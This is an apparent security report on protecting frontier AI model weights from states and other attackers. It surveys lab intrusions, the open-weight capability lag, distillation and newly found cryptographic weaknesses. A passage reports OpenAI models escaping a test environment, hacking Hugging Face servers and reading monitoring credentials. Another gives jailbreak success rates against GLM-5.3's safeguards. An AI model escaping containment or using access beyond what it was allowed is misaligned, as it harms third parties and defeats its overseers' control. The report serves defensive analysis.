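The known intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed messages, accounts, code and passwords. They involved outside hackers, contractors and, in one case, a lab's own models.

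| Incident | What the intruder reached | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker at OpenAI, 2023 | Internal staff discussions | No known access |
| Contractors using an Anthropic model, spring 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview without permission | Not taken |
| Attack on OpenAI through a developer tool, 2026 | Two employees' devices and some credentials | No known access |
| OpenAI models under test, July 2026 | Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's internal systems | No known access |
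| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Employees' accounts and an internal code repository | No known access |

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI shows that a small team using a public model can reach a lab's internal code. The Hacker News reported in September that three of the firm's researchers used Claude Opus 5 to combine two flaws and take over several OpenAI employees' accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, the company's coding agent. They then reached an internal code repository. The break-in does not prove that OpenAI's weights were within reach, because a lab can guard its weights much better than it guards staff accounts.

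Stolen code could still help a later theft by showing an attacker how a lab's systems work and where they are weak. A state that got into the same repository would have had good reason to keep its access secret and continue reading the code.

Hackers compromised a popular open-source developer tool that OpenAI's staff used. Memeburn's *OpenAI code security issue* reports that the hackers reached two employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material. They didn't have to attack OpenAI's defences directly, because the company had installed the compromised software itself.

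The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission did not need to exploit a software flaw either. Nobody took any weights, so Anthropic could end the misuse once an outsider reported it.

Other companies that work with the labs are targets too. Fortune reported in April that Mercor, a start-up that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, had confirmed a major data breach. Anthropic's September report also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its keys to several providers' models. He then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. He was trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but the more than a dozen methods he tried all failed. He went to this much trouble just to use an unreleased model, and a state has at least as much reason to try to steal the weights.

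OpenAI's own models, not a human attacker, caused the Hugging Face incident. In July they escaped from an environment meant to contain them while OpenAI tested their hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for part of the company's security monitoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* adds that the models used four accounts on outside services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data.

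OpenAI did not learn of the breach at Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a week, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could move about 76 terabytes, enough for 38 copies of a two-terabyte model. A limit of 10 megabits per second would have limited a thief to about 38 percent of one copy. Nothing suggests that the models tried to take weights, but the incident shows why a lab needs a physical limit on bandwidth that still works when its monitoring fails.

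It also shows that isolation can fail in a way its designers did not expect. The models found a recently disclosed flaw in a machine underneath their test environment, and the isolation depended on that machine's software. Meta, like Anthropic, has since said that its models hacked real systems during tests. An enclave for weights should be simpler and more tightly controlled than a test environment, but SL5 requires it to withstand people and models who are deliberately looking for a way out.

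States are also trying methods other than hacking. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases behind the industry's growing concern. Anthropic has told investors that people have applied for jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices in response to such threats. A spy hired by a lab may have legitimate access to systems that a hacker would need months to reach.

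### Why the lack of a known theft is weak evidence

No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, and none of the incidents above is a confirmed case. But the public learns only of intrusions that are detected and disclosed. *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (Paganini, 2024) reports that OpenAI neither announced the breach nor told law enforcement. It became public more than a year later, when The New York Times reported it. OpenAI said that the hacker had not reached its source code or customer data. A lab that lost its weights might have even stronger reasons to stay silent, such as protecting its share price or complying with a government request for secrecy.

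Careless attackers are more likely to be detected. In the 2025 campaign, Claude received thousands of requests, at times several a second, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered its alarms. A group that spread the same work over months and many accounts would have been harder to catch. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, so they do not show what is typical.

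Model providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can see only the misuse of their own models, and a state that runs an open-weight or domestic model on its own machines sends them no requests. The victim sees the traffic but usually not the model behind it, and may have to guess from the attack's speed whether AI was used, as Britain did. Fast automated tools without AI could look similar, and a model told to work slowly might pass for a person. Official counts of AI-enabled attacks can therefore be too high or too low, though attacks by the most capable states are the most likely to be missing.

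The formula for the chance of a theft can show how little the silence tells us. Let q be the chance that a theft becomes public during the period. If no theft has become public, the chance that at least one has happened in secret is

1 − exp(−(1 − q)hW).

At the invented rate of 0.3 thefts a year, the chance of at least one theft in two years is 45 percent before accounting for the lack of a public case. That lack lowers the chance to 38 percent if only one theft in five would become public, and to 6 percent if nine in ten would. The share for weight theft is probably closer to one in five, because copying leaves the original in place and a state gains by hiding what it has. A state that used a stolen model only inside its intelligence services would give outsiders little to notice.

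Even if no theft has happened, the labs' defences may not be the reason. Most stolen models soon lose their value, so states may have preferred to use their best hackers and zero-days on other targets. They would choose differently if a model could automate AI research, and a lab's clean record against less determined attackers would then be weak evidence of how it would fare.

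## How quickly frontier hacking ability reaches states

The state groups caught so far used weaker models than the ones that broke into Zero Energy. The offence date depends on when a state can get a model that strong and start using it. Researchers have mostly measured how soon a state could get one, by timing how long downloadable models take to match closed ones. Any government can privately run a model once its weights are published, so this delay is roughly the longest a state would have to wait. A state may get similar abilities sooner from an unpublished domestic model.

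### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It tested open-weight models on 70 of its short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges. It then matched each model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for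 testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February.

AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can. With a lag of six to ten months, the ratio would be about 2.4 to 4.4.

The closed models that open models have matched all came out before the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer that keeps up with steady progress may take much longer to match a sudden leap. AISI said its result was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat those jumps.

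The next Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, repeated only some of those results. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three and a half months after Mythos Preview first did so. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. The testers also gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of basic knowledge.

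Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer a month later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it was strong at building complete exploits without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview less than five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent researchers also found the model dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* how they used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. This is easier than finding a zero-day, because the fix shows where the flaw is.

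The lag is longer on a broader measure, Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scores where the closed models stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back from its release in August puts GLM-5.3 behind Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October instead, which would put the two models roughly level.

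| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Progress through cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| First completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | About 3½ months |
| Building complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | Nearly 5 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

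The shortest lag in the table is for succeeding once, so a spy agency that needs an attack to work on the first attempt would wait longer. If open models take four to seven months to match GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November 2026, they will do so between March and June 2027. That range assumes they can match another large jump as fast as they matched earlier progress.

Access to a strong model also doesn't immediately lead to successful attacks. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, there was little public evidence of greater harm. Lambert became less confident after a wave of serious software flaws became public in October, but still expected attacks to increase gradually rather than suddenly. His evidence is better for crime than for espionage, which usually stays hidden.

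### What the Five Eyes agencies predicted

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026).

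The agencies named no country or level of ability, and did not say when a hostile state would be able to breach hardened targets. They were addressing business leaders, and mostly advised them to install updates faster, replace old systems and limit access. Others have read more into what they wrote. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported it as a forecast that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available to the public within the year, and the US congressman Andrew Garbarino said it underscored warnings that China was months, or even weeks, from matching American models.

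The agencies' urgency deserves some weight because they see classified intelligence, although they cited none of it. GLM-5.3 and the Zero Energy results both came within six months of the warning, but almost any fast progress would have fitted a warning that general. It therefore does little to narrow the estimate of the lag.

### What mass querying can copy

Chinese companies can also shorten the lag by training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. On 8 September, NSA (2026) announced a joint advisory on this with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets,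 intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

In February, Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, according to Lawfare. At that rate, a single account might not look very unusual. KEYT reports that the companies also used grey-market middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around the American firms' restrictions.

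The agencies inferred from the scale of the copying that it was central to how these companies develop models. That may overstate its role, since a large model learns from trillions of tokens and the copied answers amount to billions of tokens. But a good worked solution can be much more useful than ordinary text, especially late in training, when a model learns to plan tasks and use tools.

A company that copies a model by training on its answers does not get the weights. It needs its own base model, good enough to learn from the answers, and can learn only from what the service returns. It gets little from hacking requests that the service refuses, and nothing from a model the lab keeps to itself. The copied answers also can't cover every setback an agent might meet on an unfamiliar network. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at exploits supports the allegation that Moonshot copied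 American models. Copying could explain the weakness, but Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking.

Copying can give a developer a good starting point, and the developer can then fill some of these gaps by letting its model practise. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so the model can learn from its own successes without a stronger model to imitate. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said all the gains came from further training of this kind, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

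If a state's companies can copy much of a public model by querying it, the state has less to gain from stealing that model's weights. The weights of an unreleased model keep their full value to the state, because nobody outside the lab can query the model.

### What slows diffusion

China's main disadvantage is its limited computing power. About 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This makes it harder for Chinese companies to train a much larger base model or run thousands of experiments. If the next leap in hacking ability comes mainly from scale, China's lag could grow.

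The shortage of computing power does much less to stop a state from using a model it already has. A full-length run on AISI's range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The $10 million that RAND assumes for a standard state operation would pay for 10,000 exploits like those against Firefox, at $1,000 each. In practice, the state would run out of suitable flaws and trained staff before it ran out of computing power.

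American companies can also slow the spread of hacking ability by withholding their best models. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before GLM-5.3 appeared. But withholding a model helps only if attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. After the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the company shut off access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CyberScoop points out that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what had prompted the controls.

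Chinese developers could start withholding models too. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test its safeguards, though Baptista and Chen report that the company also presented the model as a challenge to the restrictions on access to Mythos. If a Chinese company withheld its next model, the open-weight lag would appear to grow even though the Chinese government might still have access to the model. AISI's measurements would then make the danger look more distant than it was.

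### Why public services are a poor tool for stealing weights

A state can avoid the lag by misusing a publicly available AI service, as in the Chinese campaign of 2025. The middlemen who help companies copy models could also supply a spy agency with accounts on such services.

But a public AI service is much less attractive for an attack on the lab that runs it. A spy who asked Claude to help break into Anthropic would give the company a record of the plan. If the spy used another American company's model, that company might still warn Anthropic or the US government. The spy could disguise some of the work, such as writing tools or sorting stolen files, but the most revealing steps would be safer on a private model.

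A private model also has weaker safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude with its safeguards on. For a top-priority operation against a lab, the lag that matters is therefore probably the months a state needs to get a good private model, even though public services offer stronger models today.

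The state then has to connect the model to its tools and train people to use it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the danger comes from the whole system, including the software around the model and how much freedom the model has. It adds that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that sells cyber services, and its report gives few details. If the report is right, at least one state has already done much of the preparation and could quickly use a better model.

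### Why a state gains more, and may need less

A state can do more with a given model than a criminal can, because the state can supply what the model lacks. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each of nine but only a 20 percent chance of completing the other. The model alone would succeed about 8 percent of the time, and so would a criminal who used it without a zero-day. A state hacker who could always complete the hard step with a stockpiled zero-day would succeed about 39 percent of the time.

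States also hold large amounts of stolen and intercepted data that they have never had enough analysts to read. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether models could link accounts belonging to the same person in invented social media posts. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a collection that a person would need 2.5 hours just to read. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best closed models except on the hardest cases. A state could use this skill to find lab employees who might be open to bribery or blackmail, and an air gap would not prevent that. The lag before states get this ability may be much shorter than the lag for building exploits.

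But states already have many of the abilities that a model gives criminals. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects privately run models to transform much criminal and quasi-state hacking because they can help with many tasks at once. AI could greatly improve a crime syndicate's access to zero-days, but RAND already gives a top-priority state operation a chance above 80 percent of having many ready to use, so AI can add less than 20 percentage points to that chance.

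A state's standard operations have more room to improve than its top-priority ones. RAND scores standard operations as much less likely to get digital access to an air-gapped network. A leading state can also run many more of them, so if AI closed even part of that gap, the state could attack labs with close to its best capability far more often. AI could then raise the rate of theft considerably without making the state's best hackers much better.

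## The historical record: how long known cryptographic weaknesses wait to be exploited

Most of the attacks described so far go around encryption, by stealing passwords or exploiting faulty software. In late 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption itself. On 2 December the US government disclosed that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but it did not name the schemes. Past cases give a rough idea of how long states take to exploit such a weakness and how long everyone else takes to replace the scheme. In the two clearest cases, attackers exploited the weakness before everyone else had replaced the scheme.

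### What cryptography does for the weights

| Use | What an attacker could do after breaking it |
|---|---|
| Encrypted links between sites | Read the weights as they pass, or later from a recording |
| Encrypted stored copies | Read a stolen drive |
| Signed code | Run a hostile program where only approved ones should run |
| Proof that hardware is genuine | Pass off a fake or altered chip and receive the weights |

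Links and stored copies use symmetric ciphers such as AES, which encrypt and decrypt data with the same secret key. Two sites that don't yet share a key use public-key cryptography to agree on one over a line that others may be tapping. In the elliptic-curve version, everyone knows a starting point G on a curve. One site picks a secret number a and sends aG, the point it reaches by adding G to itself a times. The other picks b and sends bG. Both sites can then calculate abG and turn it into a key. An eavesdropper sees G, aG and bG, but needs a or b to find the key. On a 256-bit curve, the best published method for finding either number with an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps.

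An attacker who found a much faster method could calculate the key and read everything encrypted with it, even if AES remained secure. Many digital signatures rely on the same mathematics. An attacker who had the private key behind a signature could sign a program that copies out the weights, and the machines in an enclave would accept it. If an attacker could forge the proof of identity that Thiergart and colleagues require of each accelerator, the lab might send its weights to the wrong chip.

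One mathematical discovery can defeat several layers of defence at once. The two encryption devices on each long-distance SL5 link come from different suppliers, but they would both fail if they used the same method to agree on keys and that method were broken. Government certification does not remove this risk, because it checks a device against approved methods, which may turn out to be weak.

Even when a scheme is broken, an attacker who wants the weights still has to tap the right cable, steal a drive, or get a forged program or chip into the building. A state can do these things much more easily than a criminal can.

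### Four past cases

The table shows the time from the first clear public warning about each scheme to the first known or suspected exploitation by a state, and to the scheme's retirement. Some systems keep using old schemes for years, so the retirement dates mark when a major company or standards body stopped accepting them.

| Scheme | Public warning | State use | Gap to use | Retirement | Gap to retirement |
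|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | August 2004 | Flame, by February 2010 | 5½ years | Windows, February 2014 | 9½ years |
| SHA-1 | February 2005 | None known | – | Main browsers, early 2017 | 12 years |
| Dual_EC | August 2007 | Juniper firewalls, 2012 (probably a state) | 5 years | NIST, April 2014 | Almost 7 years |
| 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman | 2005 | Suspected, by 2013 | 8 years at most, if the suspicion is right | Chrome, 2016 | 11 years |

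MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so if two files share a fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In August 2004 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced pairs of inputs with the same MD5 fingerprint. In December 2008 another team used 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare two certificates with matching fingerprints. A certificate is a file used to confirm who owns a key. A commercial certificate authority signed the harmless one, and the team moved the signature to the other, which let them issue valid certificates for any website.

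Flame, a spying tool that researchers found in the Middle East in May 2012, used a similar method against Microsoft. Its forged certificate made it look like a genuine Windows update. The certificate was dated February 2010, only 14 months after the public demonstration. Flame's makers, whom press reports identified as the United States and Israel, had used an unpublished collision method, so they evidently had expert cryptographers. They also needed a target that still trusted MD5, and found one in a Microsoft licensing service. This shows that one neglected service can leave a company vulnerable even after years of migration elsewhere. Flame is the closest precedent for an attack on an enclave that accepts only signed code.

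SHA-1, another hash function, had a better outcome. In February 2005 Wang and two colleagues showed how to find a collision in about 2^69 steps, too many for anyone to try at the time. In February 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research centre CWI produced a collision in about 2^63 steps. Browsers had begun rejecting SHA-1 certificates only weeks earlier, so as far as the public knows, defenders finished just in time.

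Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted as a standard, generates the random numbers that computers need to create keys. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose its constants could keep a secret number that let them predict its output. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in its firewalls anyway, with its own constants. In 2012 intruders replaced one of those constants, which would have let them decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper found the change in December 2015. Bloomberg later reported that investigators blamed a group linked to the Chinese government.

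Diffie-Hellman is an older way of agreeing on keys, based on very large prime numbers. US guidance from 2005 advised against relying on 1024-bit primes after 2010. Many servers used the same few primes, so an attacker could do one huge calculation for a prime and then break each connection that used it with little extra computation. In 2015 a group of academics estimated that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars could do that calculation in about a year, and that breaking one common prime would expose two-thirds of a major class of VPN servers. They noted that leaked NSA documents on decrypting VPN traffic were consistent with the agency having done this, though nobody has proved that it did. Of RAND's classes of attack, only a top-priority state operation could afford such a machine.

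### What the gaps can show

In the two cases with good evidence that attackers used the weakness, the attack came about five years after the warning. Retiring the scheme took seven to twelve years across all four cases. Defenders therefore cannot count on replacing a scheme before states exploit it, even after a clear public warning.

The gaps between a weakness becoming public and a state using it are upper bounds, because a state may have used the weakness for years before anyone noticed. Flame's makers, for example, could have forged earlier certificates that nobody has found. A state may also know of a weakness before the public does, which would make the real gap negative. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA understood differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, but academics did not publish it until about 1990. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points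 out that the public has no detailed record of American codebreaking successes since the Second World War. He asks whether the NSA already knew about the latest weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

Four cases are too few to give a useful average. They are also among the most famous because something dramatic happened, whereas many published weaknesses never lead to a practical attack. For SHA-1, the wait has no upper bound, because nobody has found a state exploiting the weakness.

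The causes of delay also differed. Juniper's intruders only had to change a constant in the company's code, which required no mathematics beyond what was known in 2007. With 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman, the main obstacle was money. A state with a large budget and good access to suppliers could therefore have moved much faster than the gaps suggest.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether defenders will replace a scheme in time. Let x be how long the data must stay secret, y how long the migration will take, and z how long it will be until an attacker can break the old scheme. Data is at risk if

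x + y > z.

The last message under the old scheme goes out after y years and must stay secret for another x. If the attack arrives within those x + y years, an attacker who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret. This is why agencies worry about attackers who collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. In NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), three US agencies warned that this could happen once large quantum computers exist. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, repeats the warning.

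For government secrets, x can be 75 years or more, according to the computer scientist Steven Bellovin in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), who was describing how long the NSA wants to keep some of its secrets. If x is 75 years, even an instant migration leaves data at risk from an attack that arrives 74 years from now.

Model weights lose value much faster, because open-weight models have recently caught up within months. If a stolen model's value halves every H years and the thief has to wait z years to decrypt it, the share of its value left is 2^(−z/H).

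| Wait before decryption | Value halves every 6 months | Value halves every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 79% |
| 1 year | 25% | 63% |
| 2 years | 6% | 40% |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 10% |

The half-lives are invented, but they show why intercepting weights now is a poor plan if the attack is five years away. Suppose a model's value halves every six months, and a state would not want a model that had lost more than three-quarters of its value. The weights are then worth stealing for one year, so x is one year. A lab that needs six months to migrate is at risk only if the attack arrives within a year and a half.

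A copy sent t years from now is still valuable when the attack arrives if t + x > z, so the copies at risk are those the lab sends between z − x and y years from now. If x is one year, y is half a year and z is 1.2 years, these are the copies sent between about ten weeks and six months from now.

A model that could automate AI research might keep its value longer in a country that could not build one, but even there a thief who waited a long time would lose much of the advantage.

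Interception's big advantage for the thief is that a limit on outgoing traffic does not slow it down. When a lab installs a new model at another site over a network, the lab itself sends the whole file, and a spy who taps the cable outside the building gets an encrypted copy without setting off any alarm inside. Storing two terabytes is cheap, so the spy could keep every new version in case one becomes readable. As labs add sites, they give the spy more cables to tap. Carrying the weights between enclaves on encrypted drives, as the SL5 Standard requires for large transfers, avoids this problem.

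Some of a lab's other secrets stay valuable longer than its weights do. Background questionnaires can reveal debts or family troubles that make an employee vulnerable to blackmail for decades. Building plans are useful for as long as the building stands, and research ideas may stay useful longer than the model they went into. A state that decrypts old messages could use them to plan a theft of the lab's current weights.

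Signatures are different because nobody can use a future attack to run a forged program in the past. For them x is zero, and the lab is safe if it stops trusting the old scheme everywhere before an attack works. Valsorda (2026) stresses in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable trusted keys remain. A lab that adopts a new signature scheme but leaves one machine trusting an old key could still fall to the kind of attack Flame used.

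### The lattice results of November 2026

Most post-quantum cryptography in the new American standards relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about these grids appear hard even for a quantum computer. The main standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker.

On 30 November Anthropic published AI-generated results on these lattices. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company said the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Bellovin jokes that the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

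The results matter for weight security because labs are moving to structured lattices and might have to migrate again if AI kept improving the attack. Valsorda is more reassured, because the labs have evidently been looking for flaws in the new standards and the best attack they have published is completely theoretical. This is decent evidence that there is no easy attack, although today's models could have missed one.

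### The unpublished discoveries

In their joint warning of 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data.

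On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source (Anthropic, 2026). They said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

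Nobody has officially named the schemes involved. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the Go programming language, infers that they are 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, which protect much of the internet. The NSA told operators to look for several related schemes and for elliptic curves other than two larger ones. It did not list RSA, the other common public-key method. Valsorda also infers that the attack works on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a big advance in quantum computers, and the agencies mention no such advance.

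P-256's absence from the NSA's approved list may have an innocent explanation. In *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, Martin (2026) reports the cryptographer Adam Back's objection that the list has excluded P-256 since 2015. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) adds that the NSA usually approves only one scheme from each family, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure.

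Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) calculates that about 23 percent of unexpired web certificates depend on such keys. About two-thirds of those come from Google's own certificate authority, which Hurst founded. Fear of quantum computers does not explain why Google would move only from P-256, because a quantum computer would break the larger P-384 curve at about the same time. Hurst also cites Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which describes a significant advance in attacks with ordinary computers on at least one widely used public-key system.

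This evidence makes a weakness in P-256 likely, but it does not show that anyone can exploit it yet. Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is "broken", but he cautions that cryptographers use the word for any scheme that is weaker than its designers intended.

Small improvements can determine whether an attack is practical. Suppose a machine can do a billion billion steps per second (an invented figure). If a method reduced the work on a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^100, the attack would be about 270 million times faster but would still take 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would take two weeks. The public does not know where the new method falls between such extremes.

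Valsorda suggests that the agencies' phrase could describe an attack that works now but costs so much that few organisations can run it. That reading is speculative, but if it is right, those few organisations would be the states that AI labs most need to keep out. An attack that cost $100 million per key would be too expensive to use on ordinary web traffic, but could be worth the price for the weights of a leading model.

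### How fast the labs can migrate

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. This would be far quicker than any retirement in the table of past cases. The June executive order gives the US government until 2030 to replace key agreement in its most important systems, until 2031 to replace their signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. According to Soghoian, NIST says it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old schemes.

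Labs can protect their links first, because the software already exists. Valsorda recommends a hybrid of Curve25519 and the lattice standard ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. If Curve25519 has been broken, the hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM, which is still much better than the curve alone. Signatures will take longer. Where post-quantum signatures are not yet available, he suggests RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits or the P-384 curve, but he warns that both are only temporary.

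Hurst notes that Chrome's deadline covers public certificate authorities, but not those that organisations run for themselves, and that it does not apply to a website's own key. A lab may use private certificates for its internal machines, so it would have to find and replace those itself. AI agents could do much of that work.

The labs also depend on their suppliers and the companies that own their sites. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two labs and two other companies in backing a faster transition. Three other site owners, SpaceXAI, Fluidstack and G42, did not sign, though they may be migrating too.

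Hardware could be the slowest part of the migration. A lab may not be able to update a fixed key built into a chip to check its software or prove its identity. The NSA warns that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to expensive replacements. Labs are buying enormous numbers of accelerators, so each month they accept old designs adds to the chips they may have to replace or stop trusting with the weights. Mosca's y, the time migration takes, could be several years for those chips even if it is six months for the links.

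Soghoian fears that companies will rush the migration, without the years of planning and testing that preceded Y2K, and take down important systems.

### Whether AI shortens the lag

To turn a weakness into a usable attack, someone has to develop a practical method, write the code, run the computation, and get into a position to use the result. AI can greatly speed up the first two steps. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. The stronger one was against HAWK, a signature scheme NIST was considering as a future standard. The model did that research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

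With HAWK, a theoretical weakness and a working attack appeared almost together. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and that anyone can run the code to confirm it recovers keys. An AI model can check its own work the same way and keep improving it. The model's second result was a faster attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Green notes that people find such partial speed-ups much harder to verify. Neither result affected a system in use.

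HAWK was newer than the schemes that protect the internet, and far fewer people had tried to break it, so it may have been an unusually easy target. But just over four months later, the government announced that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

AI helps less when an attack needs a lot of computing. Between 2005 and 2017, better mathematics made the attack on SHA-1 about 60 times faster, but carrying it out also required much cheaper computers. AI might have found the better method in weeks without making the remaining calculation affordable. A state with large AI data centres could use some of their chips for such a calculation, although those chips don't suit every attack.

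Suppose the five-year gap in the clearest past cases consisted of four years of research and one year of everything else. If AI made the research ten times faster, the gap would fall to 1.4 years. A lab that migrated in six months would protect its signatures in time. But if x is one year, x + y would be 1.5 years, slightly more than z, so any copies of the weights sent over the old links in the last five weeks before migration would still be at risk.

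That calculation assumes a hostile state starts now, but it may have started earlier or not at all. Since the labs have kept their methods secret, a state that hasn't already found the weakness would have to find it independently, though Google's choice of P-256 suggests where to look. Two American companies also made discoveries separately, but the joint statement does not say whether they found the same weakness. If they did, a third laboratory with a similar model could probably find it too.

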